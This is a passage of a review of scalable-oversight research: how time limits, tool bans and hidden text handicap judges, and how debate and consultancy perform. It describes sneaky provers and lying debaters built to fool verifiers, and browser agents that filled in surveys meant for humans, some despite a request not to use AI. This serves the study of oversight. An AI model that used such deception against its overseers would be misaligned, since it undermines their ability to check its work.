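
Researchers can also use a time limit to measure how easy solutions are to check, by giving judges the same number of seconds for each one and comparing their accuracy across solutions. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They call a solution legible if a person can check it fully enough to spot any errors.

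The study's 75 human judges had 45 seconds to decide whether a worked solution to a grade-school maths problem was valid. The instructions banned scratch paper, calculators, ChatGPT and the internet, and warned that judges might not have time to read everything, which was by design. Judges who ran out of time had to guess. The team paid judges for completing tasks, did not tell them whether their answers were right, and capped their work at four hours to limit learning and fatigue. It removed four judges who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgements.

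In a sample problem, judges had to check the total weight of a container holding a frog, a beetle, a toad, a snake and a bird. The problem and its solution run to more than 230 words, excluding the sums, and take 43 to 85 seconds to read once at the pace Bowman and colleagues assumed for stories. Judges had to read such a solution quickly to finish it, so the limit tested whether they could spot its errors while skimming.

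Kirchner and colleagues first trained a large model from the GPT-4 family solely to get the right answer. It became good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible. Judges had reliably told the original model's correct and incorrect solutions apart, but they were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions, especially on problems that model could not reliably solve. OpenAI reported in its summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), that judges made nearly twice as many errors with the trained model's solutions.

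The prover-verifier game was meant to prevent this. The prover is the large model that writes solutions, and the verifier is a small model judge that scores how likely they are to be correct. In the main set-up, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round had two phases:

1. **Verifier training.** The team trained the verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds, so that it learned to score correct ones higher.
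2. **Prover training.** A prompt told the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a sneaky prover for incorrect ones that did.

Suppose V is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of all the solutions the prover wrote for that problem in the same role. The reward was then

- V, if V was above zero and the solution fitted the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky);
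- −V, if V was above zero and the solution did not fit the role;
- −1, if V was zero or below.

A solution that convinced the verifier less than average therefore lost reward even if it fitted the role. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put fitting the role first, but training went worse. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, and that the verifier learned to recognise those styles instead of the mistakes.

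The sneaky prover is meant to make the verifier harder to fool. The verifier trains on its successful tricks in the next round, so they stop working and the prover has to find new ones. In one example problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. By the third, its arithmetic was correct, but it multiplied Aliya's age by five to get Shawna's. A judge without a calculator can spot the first mistake from one line, but has to go back to the question to spot the second.

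Verifiers that were much smaller or larger worked badly. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers. When it had as much compute as the prover, it did not become harder to fool over the rounds. The researchers could not rule out poorly tuned settings as the cause.

As the rounds went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and needed less time to label a solution correctly. The paper plots these changes but does not state percentages in the text. By the end, judges did about as well on the helpful prover's solutions as on the original model's, and the prover solved many more problems than the original model. Rewarding correctness alone had made solutions harder to check, but OpenAI reports that the helpful prover kept only half of the improvement in problem-solving accuracy that this training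 had produced.

The evidence that judges became worse at recognising sneaky solutions over the rounds is weaker, because it comes from an earlier pilot with ten judges and a one-minute limit. The judges saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have changed their accuracy, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. The pilot also gives the closest comparison with ordinary RLHF. When the researchers rewarded a prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solution was correct, the judges' accuracy did not change significantly over the rounds.

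Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve a problem and another could rewrite the solution for a checker. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes training a solver for correctness first, then a "translator" that turns its solutions into a form that less capable systems can check. The translated solutions may also be easier for people to check, if what helps small verifiers also helps people who are short on time. The main evidence for that link is the 45-second study.

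### Ten minutes for a court file

Court staff face time limits in their ordinary work. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, a court can rule for the plaintiff by default after checking that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County sends its staff up to 30,000 requests a year for these judgments in debt-collection cases. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* that the court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on each request, which averages 55 pages.

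The team's own assistants spent an average of 14.1 minutes per case checking 188 judgements that the court had granted. They found that 4% had defects serious enough to rule out a judgement, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors the plaintiff should have corrected first.

Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant on GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, that marks each of seven requirements as satisfied or not and cites the passages it relied on. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without it. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. The team based this limit on average times in a pilot, and allowed more than the court's four minutes because the students were new to the work. If a student had not finished a requirement, the website marked it as satisfied.

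With the assistant, accuracy on the average requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, and judges saved 12.8 seconds per requirement, or 25.9%. Those figures imply that unassisted judges spent about 49 seconds per requirement, or just under six minutes on all seven, while assisted judges needed a little over four minutes. Judges therefore typically had time to spare, whereas Wen's readers always used up their three minutes. This allowed the researchers to measure how much time the assistant saved.

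The accuracy figures overstate the assistant's value in one respect. Most requirements in the files were in order, so a judge who marked all of them satisfied without opening a file would also have scored about 94%. Judges' results on the defects are more informative. Across the 204 reviews in each group, the files contained 89 failed requirements. Unassisted judges accepted 22 of them as satisfied, a false positive rate of 25%, and assisted judges accepted 14, or 16%. Three quarters of that improvement came from one requirement, that the plaintiff must not ask for more than the original complaint did, where assisted judges caught 17 of 18 defects and unassisted judges caught 11. On the debtor's address, assisted judges caught one fewer defect than unassisted judges. The assistant had a larger effect on false alarms, reducing how often judges rejected requirements that were in order, which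 unassisted judges often did.

A judge who runs out of time is automatically counted as accepting the remaining requirements, and since most of those are met, the judge is usually scored as correct. A tighter limit could therefore leave measured accuracy almost unchanged, or even raise it, while judges missed more defects.

According to Worledge and colleagues, a shorter limit might leave unassisted judges too little time to review a case thoroughly, which could widen the assistant's lead in catching defects. It would also reduce the measured time saving, which would disappear if both groups always used all the time allowed. The students also had less experience than court staff, and they had an explicit checklist, which is not standard at the court. The team is planning a year-long study with the court.

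## Taking away web search, calculators and code execution

A judge who is denied tools but not time can make up for part of the loss by working longer. Doing sums on paper or tracing a short program line by line is slow, but a careful person can usually get the right answer. But someone who has never learned what a negative covenant is in property law will not work it out by thinking for longer.

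Banning calculators or code execution mainly slows judges down, while banning web search deprives them of knowledge. The slowdown does the most harm when judges also have a time limit, as in the 45-second maths experiment by Kirchner and colleagues. Having tools does not guarantee good judgement, since the programmers tested by Wen and colleagues could run code and still approved many wrong programs.

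### Exam questions with no timer

The main experiment on a search ban is the second half of Bowman and colleagues' study. Its questions came from MMLU, which draws largely on practice tests for high-school, university and professional exams. Four other judges followed the same procedure as on QuALITY, with the same chat model but no timer. When working alone, they could not use web search or any other outside resource. The paper does not mention calculators. It states the ban only for unassisted judges, but the ban probably applied to assisted judges too, because the paper describes them as having limited ability to fact-check the model.

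| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| One judge alone | 57.2% |
| Four judges alone, voting | 66.0% |
| Model, direct answer | 57.2% |
| Model, best of 20 reasoning attempts | 65.6% |
| One judge with the model | 75.4% |
| Four judges with the model, voting | 78.0% |
| Experts (hypothesised) | 90.0% |

The average judge recovered (75.4 − 57.2) / (90.0 − 57.2), or about 55% of the gap. This figure depends on the hypothesised expert score of 90%. It would be 65% if experts scored 85%, and 48% if they scored 95%.

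On QuALITY, voting helped assisted judges far more than unassisted ones. On MMLU it helped unassisted judges more, adding 8.8 points to their score and 2.6 to the assisted score. This is probably because people remember different facts, so four people together know more of the answers than one does. The four assisted judges all relied on the same model for facts, so they probably shared its errors, and without the web they had few ways to find them.

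Bowman and colleagues left out a trivia expert who scored 84% without help. Including this judge would have raised average unassisted accuracy from 57.2% to about 62.6%. As with the speed-reader, the researchers could not fully rule out cheating. Multiple-choice questions of this kind are common on the web, so a quick search might have turned up the questions and their answers. The researchers cannot tell from the score alone whether the judge remembered the answers or looked them up.

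### Claims that judges could not look up

The model's help raised MMLU judges' average stated confidence from 54% to 80% but made that confidence less accurate. Bowman and colleagues measured this with calibration error, the average difference between how sure people say they are and how often they are right. With the model's help, individual judges' calibration error rose from 6 points to 12 on MMLU but fell from 17 to 7 on QuALITY. The QuALITY judges could check what the model told them by searching the story, whereas the MMLU judges could rely only on their own knowledge and the model's consistency. When the four assisted MMLU judges' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

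One conversation shows how this happened. The judge had to identify which leadership style had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by Kurt Lewin and two colleagues. The judge asked about the experiment in general, then restarted the model and asked whether the answer was laissez-faire leadership. The model said no, and that the group with a democratic leader had been the most productive. After another restart, the judge asked about authoritarian leadership, and the model firmly rejected that too. The judge chose "democratic", but the correct answer was "authoritarian".

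The judge might have settled the question in a minute with a web search. Even without one, the judge had a clue, because the model's last reply contradicted the one before it by claiming that "participative" leadership had beaten both the authoritarian and democratic styles. Restarting the model and comparing its answers can expose a guess, but here the model rejected the correct answer consistently enough to be believed.

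Judges learned to trust the model's facts and distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. This partly meant trusting the model where they could not check it, since a person can redo a sum without tools but cannot look up a fact. It worked well on average because the 2022 model was usually right about facts.

A reanalysis of the MMLU data in *Confirmation bias* raises doubts about how much the judges were overseeing the model. Assisted judges were significantly less likely to be right when their conversation went beyond one turn, both in the original data and in a replication. Judges may have talked longer about harder questions, but the pattern also fits a strategy in which judges answer when they know the answer and otherwise accept the model's. That strategy can be more accurate than either the judge or the model alone, even if the judge never catches a model error. It works only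 while people know things that the model does not, and that advantage shrinks as models improve.

Bowman and colleagues did not test judges who had a search engine but no model. An ordinary search might have added some of the 18 points that the model added. Real supervisors will usually have a search engine, so for them the useful measure is how much an AI adds beyond search.

### Half an hour with the web

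For some questions, a search engine adds very little. *GPQA* (Rein et al., 2023) contains 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who had or were working towards a PhD in the subject. The writers earned bonuses when experts answered correctly and when non-experts did not. The non-experts were highly skilled in other fields, had unrestricted access to the web and spent more than 30 minutes on an average question, but got only 34% right. Experts in the subject got 65%.

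Guessing would give 25%, so banning the web could have lowered these non-experts' score by only about nine points, unless it had pushed them below chance. The 31-point gap between them and the experts came from something that web access and half an hour did not give them. A non-expert can find a page about a reaction mechanism and still not know whether it applies to the molecule in the question.

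A search ban should matter most when the answer depends on a fact that a layperson would recognise on finding it, as in the question about the 1939 experiment, and least when using the fact takes training. MMLU contains both kinds of question, and Bowman and colleagues did not report results for them separately. Results under a search ban are therefore a poor guide to questions like GPQA's, where judges lack understanding as well as facts. GPQA's questions are closer to the situation scalable oversight is meant for, but their writers earned bonuses when non-experts got them wrong, so the questions understate how much searching helps on scientific questions in general.

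### Fact-checkers who could already search

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) let judges research online while checking facts. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave in late 2023 and early 2024. Judges recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, decided whether each sentence was accurate. The researchers scored these judgments against the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers.

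The AI assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, trained to do the same job. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, quoted relevant passages, explained what they implied for each claim and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted attempts and took the most common verdict. The share of attempts that agreed with this verdict was used as the assistant's confidence. The assistant was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for the average unassisted judge.

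The assistant was much weaker on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, getting only 60.5% of them right. These were the sentences the researchers wanted people to handle. They assigned judges to ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, and showed nine of the groups different parts of the assistant's work. The tenth had no help. These are the results for five of the groups on the 280 sentences:

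| What judges saw | Correct |
|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% |
| The assistant's search results | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% |
| Two full write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% |

Of the nine kinds of help, only search results with selected quotations made judges significantly more accurate. Search results alone made almost no difference, probably because judges could already run their own searches. They seem to have had trouble finding the sentence or two that mattered, which the quotations supplied.

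The assistant's verdict made judges more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Judges who saw the full write-up and verdict were right 86% of the time when the assistant was right, compared with 71.3% for unassisted judges. Their overall score of 69.8% implies they were right only about 45% of the time when the assistant was wrong, compared with 61.5% for unassisted judges. Judges who saw quotations but no reasoning or verdict scored 79.3% when the assistant was right and 64.0% when it was wrong, so the quotations helped in the first case without reducing accuracy in the second.

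In a final round of experiments, judges from the same pool had more practice, and their unassisted accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference on the 280 difficult sentences, and showing the full write-up with its verdict and confidence now made judges significantly worse. The team concluded that the help judges receive has to change as they improve.

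Web access does not protect judges from believing a confident model, since people who search for support for a plausible claim often find some. In the second study in *Confirmation bias*, participants read long answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and could check them online. One group also received research guidance from the same model. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong, and the guidance gave no overall advantage.

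None of these experiments tested judges on the same questions with and without web access, a calculator or the ability to run code. Estimates of how much a tool ban hinders judges therefore have to rely on comparisons between different tasks and different people.

### Keeping judges off the web

A tool ban is much harder to enforce than a time limit, because a web page can close after five minutes but cannot detect a phone on the judge's desk. Some experiments depend heavily on judges not looking things up, even when the researchers chose obscure topics instead of relying on a ban. In the debate study by Carro and colleagues, one pair of statements was about whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight, which anyone could look up in seconds. The human judges were right only 57.6% of the time after reading a debate, which suggests that few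 of them looked up the answers.

Cheating by unassisted judges makes AI help look less useful than it is. If 8% of the unassisted judges in an experiment like Bowman's secretly used a chatbot that gets 90% of the questions right, unassisted accuracy would rise from 57.2% to 59.8%, and the gap recovered would fall from 55% to 52%. If 30% did, unassisted accuracy would be 67.0% and the gap recovered 36%. Bowman and colleagues ran the experiment in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so this problem is more serious for anyone repeating it now.

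Both percentages are realistic. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated that workers on Mechanical Turk had used language models for 33% to 46% of their summaries of medical abstracts. Three of the same researchers then ran the task on Prolific and estimated that about a third of the summaries there came from language models (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*). In a second experiment, with 720 people, the estimate was 27.6% with no restrictions and 15.9% when the researchers directly asked workers not to use language models and showed the text as an image that couldn't be copied. Only 11 of the 31 people caught by the strictest checks admitted using a language model.

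The choice of platform now matters more than the wording of the instructions. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in mid-2025 and flagged people who repeatedly pasted in outside text or admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, where Pang, Parrish and their colleagues had recruited hurried judges a few years earlier. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants to promise not to use AI, they flagged nobody, but with 50 people in each group the difference from 8% could be chance.

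They also disabled copying and pasting for a group on Mechanical Turk, much as Wen and colleagues had done for their programmers. At least 27.5% of this group still seem to have used a language model. Useless answers, such as "yes" in reply to an open question, replaced some of the cheating and made up 29.4% of responses. Keystroke records were missing in 13.7% of cases, which suggests that those participants had switched off the code that blocked pasting.

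These checks work poorly for judging experiments because they look for pasted paragraphs, and a judge who only clicks on an option pastes nothing. Xu and Malkin found that counting switches to another browser tab missed many of the suspected users and wrongly flagged many others. The suspected users did not finish faster either, so unusually quick answers are not a reliable sign.

Stricter methods include screen recording and the locked-down browsers that some universities use for remote exams. Xu and Malkin suggest that recruitment platforms offer such browsers to researchers. Bowman and colleagues employed a few people and stayed in close contact with them. This gives researchers a better sense of whom to trust, but it did not settle the question about the judge who scored 84%.

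Software that operates a web browser for a person adds another way to cheat. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three such agents to fill in their survey. Google's Gemini agent refused every time. Anthropic's Claude agent refused all 30 times when the survey included a request not to use AI, but without that request it completed 18 of 30 attempts on the version that blocked pasting. Perplexity's agent completed 7 of 30 attempts despite the request.

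## Showing the judge only part of the evidence

Researchers can also ask a judge about a text or image but show only a fragment of it, a handicap called truncation. The judge learns about the rest only from what debaters or a consultant choose to reveal. Truncation is easier to enforce than a general ban on web search, because a cheating judge has to find one particular document. On QuALITY, though, a judge could still find most of the stories by searching for a quoted sentence, because they are free online.

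Irving and colleagues showed the judge only part of the evidence because they wanted to test debate between systems more capable than the judge, and most AI systems of 2018 were less capable than people. As a substitute for greater ability, they gave the debaters information that the judge lacked and limited how much of it the debaters could pass on. They also expected some real questions to involve far too much material for a person to read, such as a picture of the sky with ten billion pixels. Debaters could then show the judge small pieces, as long as the judge could be sure the pieces were genuine. The judge needs to see some evidence, because a debate about a coin toss teaches the judge nothing if nobody shows the coin.

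### Four or six pixels of a digit

The first judge limited in this way was a small neural network. Irving and colleagues trained it to recognise handwritten digits in the standard MNIST dataset from only four or six non-black pixels, picked at random. It got 48.2% of digits right with four pixels and 59.4% with six.

In the debate, two programs saw the whole image, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. Each named its digit, and they took turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time until the judge had four or six. The judge picked whichever of the two digits it rated more likely. Neither program could fake a pixel, but the one arguing for the wrong digit could choose genuine pixels that suggested it. Before each move, the programs simulated 10,000 continuations and checked how the judge would respond, so the results reflect nearly perfect play.

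| Pixels shown | Judge alone | Debate, liar free to change its claim | Debate, both claims fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Measured against a perfect score, debate with fixed claims recovered 71% of the gap with four pixels and 73% with six. Fixing the claims mattered so much because an honest player can then choose pixels that rule out one particular lie, instead of having to rule out all nine wrong digits with two or three pixels.

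Fixed claims also make the judge's task easier, since it compares two digits instead of ten. The liar partly offset this by choosing whichever wrong digit worked best. The middle column is a fairer comparison with the judge working alone, because the judge chose among all ten digits in both cases. In that column, debate added 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 with six.

Successful lies mostly involved the digits 8 and 9. Liars could easily make the judge mistake a 5 for an 8, or a 4 for a 9. Irving and colleagues blamed the rule that debaters could reveal only non-black pixels. Without it, an honest player could have proved that a digit was not an 8 by showing black where an 8 would be white. The damage from truncation therefore depends on what kind of evidence debaters may show as well as how much.

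The team also built a website where two people debate whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. They can talk to the judge and draw rectangles, but each may reveal only one pixel. This limit is less restrictive than it sounds, because if one debater falsely says that a certain pixel is green, the other can reveal that pixel and win. A debater who does not challenge the claim in effect concedes it. The team found that lying was extremely difficult in informal games, but left formal experiments for later.

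### Stories that judges never read

Michael and colleagues applied the same idea to text. They used QuALITY stories averaging 27,700 characters and gave the judge two possible answers to each question. The debaters had read the story, which the judge never saw. The judge had no time limit.

A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotations. The website highlighted quotations that matched the story word for word. After each round, the judge could ask questions or request evidence. The judge also stated how likely each answer was to be correct, then decided whether to accept a small penalty for another round.

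Without that penalty, a judge could have kept the debate going until the debaters had quoted the whole story. The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. One who says 90% scores about −0.15 if right and −3.3 if wrong. A judge who is 90% sure, and whose confidence is accurate, should expect to gain from another round that raises it to 92%. The score decided only a place on a leaderboard, since the researchers paid judges by the hour.

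Nineteen people took turns as judges and debaters. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debating team, and six were on the research team. GPT-4, a 2023 model, also acted as debater and consultant. Consultants had twice the character limits of a single debater, so a round could contain the same amount of text in debate and consultancy.

| Set-up | Judges correct | Average rounds | New quotations per round (limit: 500 characters) | Share of story quoted |
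|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% | 2.7 | 362 characters | 3.5% |
| Human consultancy | 74% | 4.0 | 402 characters | 5.8% |
| AI debate | 78% | 3.8 | 127 characters | 1.7% |
| AI consultancy | 80% | 4.2 | 169 characters | 2.6% |

Debate beat consultancy by ten points with human debaters, but there was no significant difference with GPT-4. The human result only just passes the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.04, meaning that a gap this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time if the two were equally good). It remained barely significant when the researchers allowed for differences between judges. The comparison was also not fully controlled, because data collection started in February 2023 but the team did not develop consultancy until June, and the participants changed in between.

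The researchers estimated reference accuracy at 92.5% rather than 100%, because debaters who knew the story sometimes thought the official answer was debatable or wrong. They did not measure judges' accuracy without help. If unassisted judges would have scored 50%, human debate recovered 34 of the 42.5 percentage points between that score and the reference, or 80% of the gap, and human consultancy recovered 56%.

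### How the quote limit works

The quote limit caps how much of the story the judge can see. Two debaters with 250 characters each can reveal up to 1.8% of an average story per round. Michael and colleagues chose their limits in a pilot, where debaters didn't always use longer limits in full and sometimes found it hard to write a coherent argument within shorter ones. The team expected that other kinds of questions might need different limits.

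However, debaters did not have to use their full allowance, and judges of human and GPT-4 debates saw very different amounts of evidence under the same rules. Human debaters used almost three quarters of their allowance, while GPT-4 used about a quarter and often repeated itself. About 35% of the text GPT-4 quoted in debates had already appeared, compared with 3% for human debaters.

More text also doesn't guarantee a better decision. Human consultants quoted more of the story than human debaters did, and their judges were less accurate. A consultant who is arguing for the wrong answer can fill the allowance with genuine but misleading passages, as the lying program did with pixels. Judges believed human consultants who argued for the wrong answer 40% of the time, but believed GPT-4 only 13% of the time. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may partly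 explain the difference.

One of the transcripts they chose as illustrations shows how the limit affects a debate. The question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer was that he wanted a scapegoat for his own plans, and the wrong one was that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. After the first round, the judge gave the wrong answer a 70% chance. The judge then asked the debater defending that answer for the whole conversation about the sale, but it was longer than the limit, so the debater could quote only part of it. The other debater quoted a line in which Pashkov plants an invoice taken from the Cubans in a stolen car, and the judge ended up 99% sure of the correct answer. In a consultancy on the same question, the judge chose the wrong answer after hearing from one person who argued for it and had no reason to mention the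 invoice.

### Fixed-length debates between language models

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, the 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, also hid QuALITY stories from its judges, but all its debaters and consultants were language models. In each of three rounds, a debater could write up to 150 words and a consultant up to 300, so no transcript exceeded 900 words. There was no separate limit on quotations. A typical story had about 7,000 tokens, so even a transcript made up entirely of quotations could have covered only about a sixth of it.

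Debaters marked their quotations, and a program compared them with the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It labelled matches as verified and everything else as unverified, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. They argue that without such a check, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was true, and the judge would have no way to find out.

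The main debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, a model from late 2023. For each argument, one copy wrote 16 drafts, and another copy without access to the story picked the most persuasive one. The team recruited 30 judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their decisions. In the final test, these judges made 953 decisions on 47 questions. Unlike the judges in the earlier study, they got no feedback on their answers.

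| What the judge saw | Human judges | Model judge (GPT-4-Turbo) |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, so the wording must contain clues to the correct answer. This suggests that 50% is too low a baseline for the human debates of Michael and colleagues, who chose their questions in a similar way. With a 60% baseline, the share of the gap recovered falls from 80% to 74%.

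In the later study, the share of the gap that debate recovered for human judges depends heavily on the reference score. Khan and colleagues had no human judges read the stories, so they cited the 89% that untimed readers scored on all HARD questions, though they expected people to do better on the study's own selection of questions. Debate recovered 97% of the gap if the reference is 89%, but 70% if it is 100%. The 60% baseline also came from a separate batch of 24 questions. The model judge scored 92.5% when it could read the story, so debate recovered a little over 60% of its gap.

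Half of the set-ups let a person comment or ask questions after each round, and the other half had judges read a finished transcript. Asking questions made no difference to accuracy in debates. This helps explain why these debates helped judges when Parrish and colleagues' timed debates had not. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists three explanations that Michael and colleagues gave for the difference: their debates were longer, their judges could ask questions, and their judges could not read the story. If questions don't improve accuracy, the longer debates and the hidden story are the more likely explanations.

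The studies also compared debate with different baselines. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments helped judges who already had quotations for both answers. The later studies compared debate with a consultancy, in which a single side chooses all the quotations. Neither tested human judges on quotations from both sides without the arguments. Khan and colleagues did test a model judge this way, and it was much more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. Much of debate's advantage over consultancy may therefore come from letting both sides choose what the judge sees. Judges in the human debates needed only 61% as much quoted text as in consultancies, which is some evidence that the arguing matters too. Michael and colleagues think judges could trust a claim that the opponent had failed to refute, even without a quotation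 to support it.

### What a careful judge can recover

More time does much less for a judge who cannot see the story than for a hurried reader, who has the story on the screen and mostly just needs time to read it. Suppose two stories contain the same quoted passages but have different correct answers. A judge who sees only those passages has no basis for giving different answers, however long they think, and so must be wrong about one of the stories. Extra time would help only if the judge could use it to get more of the text.

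Getting more text is hardest in a consultancy. The judges who worked with Michael and colleagues learned to ask consultants to extend particular quotations, or to quote from parts of the story that the judge had picked at random. Both tactics give the consultant less control over which text the judge sees. But if a judge asks for evidence against the consultant's answer, an honest consultant and a lying one can both reply that there is none.

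Both teams read the transcripts of wrong decisions and labelled the causes. A decision could have several causes, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

| Cause of the mistake | Michael and colleagues, consultancy | Michael and colleagues, debate | Khan and colleagues, consultancy | Khan and colleagues, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | – | 74% | – |
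| Honest side used the story's evidence poorly | 20% | 46% | 13% | 67% |
| Judge missed clear evidence or arguments | 20% | 38% | 11% | 25% |
| Honest debater did not answer the opponent | 0% | 21% | – | 26% |
| Correct answer was hard to show with quotations | – | – | 5% | 26% |

The percentages for human debates and consultancies are rough because they come from only about 25 mistakes each, but the pattern is similar in both studies. In consultancies, the most common cause of mistakes was evidence that the judge never saw. In debates, it was an honest debater who had the whole story and chose the wrong passages. In either case, the judge could not have recovered the missing passages by paying closer attention.

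Judges still need to take care with the evidence they see. In 38% of the mistaken judgments in human debates, the judge overlooked something clear, and in a quarter the judge had ended the debate after one round, before either side could respond to the other. The two best judges decided 36 human debates between them and were right in all of them. Khan and colleagues found that combining several judges' answers, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. They could not tell whether combining answers corrected judges' slips or honest debaters' poor choices of quotation.

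Mistakes may be most difficult to fix when the answer is hard to support with quotations. The answer may depend on how a character gradually changes over a whole story, or on something that never happens, which no passage can show. An honest debater then has the same trouble as the program that could not reveal a black pixel. Michael and colleagues expect a similar difficulty with knowledge built up from many examples, such as intuition that an expert may be unable to justify in a few lines.

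## Limits on judges that are language models

Human judges are the slowest part of a sandwiching experiment. Researchers have to recruit them, try out the instructions, and wait while each judge spends minutes on a question, so a single comparison can take weeks. In artificial sandwiching, a weakened language model takes the non-expert's place and can do the job in hours, on a far larger scale. For their 2026 comparison, Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models.

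Using a language model as the judge creates a problem if the judge and the assistant are small and large versions of the same chatbot, designed to be helpful. The judge then does best by accepting every answer the assistant gives, so a high score is not evidence of good oversight. Researchers therefore need the stronger model to mislead the judge some of the time, which debate and consultancy both guarantee.

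### How the human limits carry over

Each limit on a person has a rough equivalent for a model.

| Limit on a person | Equivalent for a model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Little knowledge or skill | A smaller or older model | A small model may know more facts than a person but reason less well |
| Little time | No written reasoning, or a cap on its length | The model still processes the whole text |
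| Hidden text | A prompt without the text, or a context window too short to hold it | The text may be in the model's training data |
| No search, calculator or code | No connection to those tools | The model cannot cheat |

Time limits are harder to apply to language models than limits on tools or information. A person with 45 seconds leaves most of a story unread, but a language model processes its entire prompt before it writes anything. Researchers can limit only how much it writes before answering, which makes it more like a person who has read the story and must answer immediately. To leave part of the story unread, they have to cut the text, which limits information instead of time.

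Tool bans are easier to enforce on models than on people, because a model without a browser cannot look anything up. But researchers cannot remove what a model learned in training. That knowledge mattered little in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, whose model judge scored 48% when it saw the questions and answers but not the stories they were about. It matters much more for exam questions and well-known scientific facts.

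A researcher can also give tools to the debaters but not to the judge. Carro and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark by Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir and two co-authors as an example of unequal access to tools. If only the debaters can run code, the judge cannot repeat a calculation and must rely on the opposing debater to expose a false result. The experiments below limit the judge's information and ability instead.

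### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden text

Before 2024, most debate experiments with language models used QuALITY and hid the story from the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, objected that a system more capable than people would differ from them in reasoning, creativity and knowledge as well as in access to a text. Their team at Google DeepMind tested nine tasks, with 128 two-answer questions from each.

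| Task | Questions | What the debaters had that the judge lacked |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Stories | The story |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles | The article |
| GPQA with explanations | Graduate-level science | An expert's explanation of the answer |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Greater ability |
| MMLU | School, university and professional exams | Greater ability |
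| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | Greater ability |
| PrOntoQA | Logic puzzles | Greater ability |
| GSM8K | School maths, with two Python programs as the options | Greater ability |
| MMMU | College questions with images | Nothing |

The two GPQA tasks use questions from the same source, so they allow a comparison between a judge who lacks a text and a judge who lacks only ability. For the logic puzzles, the researchers made the wrong option by swapping "is" and "is not" in statements in a correct chain of reasoning. For the maths problems, they had a model write 32 programs per problem, ran them, and chose one that gave the right answer and one that did not.

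The debaters and consultants were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, a 2024 model. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5, all several generations behind the systems of 2026. Of the judges, only Gemini Pro 1.5 could process images, so on MMMU the judge was as capable as the debaters. Debates and consultancies lasted three rounds, with a limit of 150 words per turn. Judges answered without writing any reasoning first.

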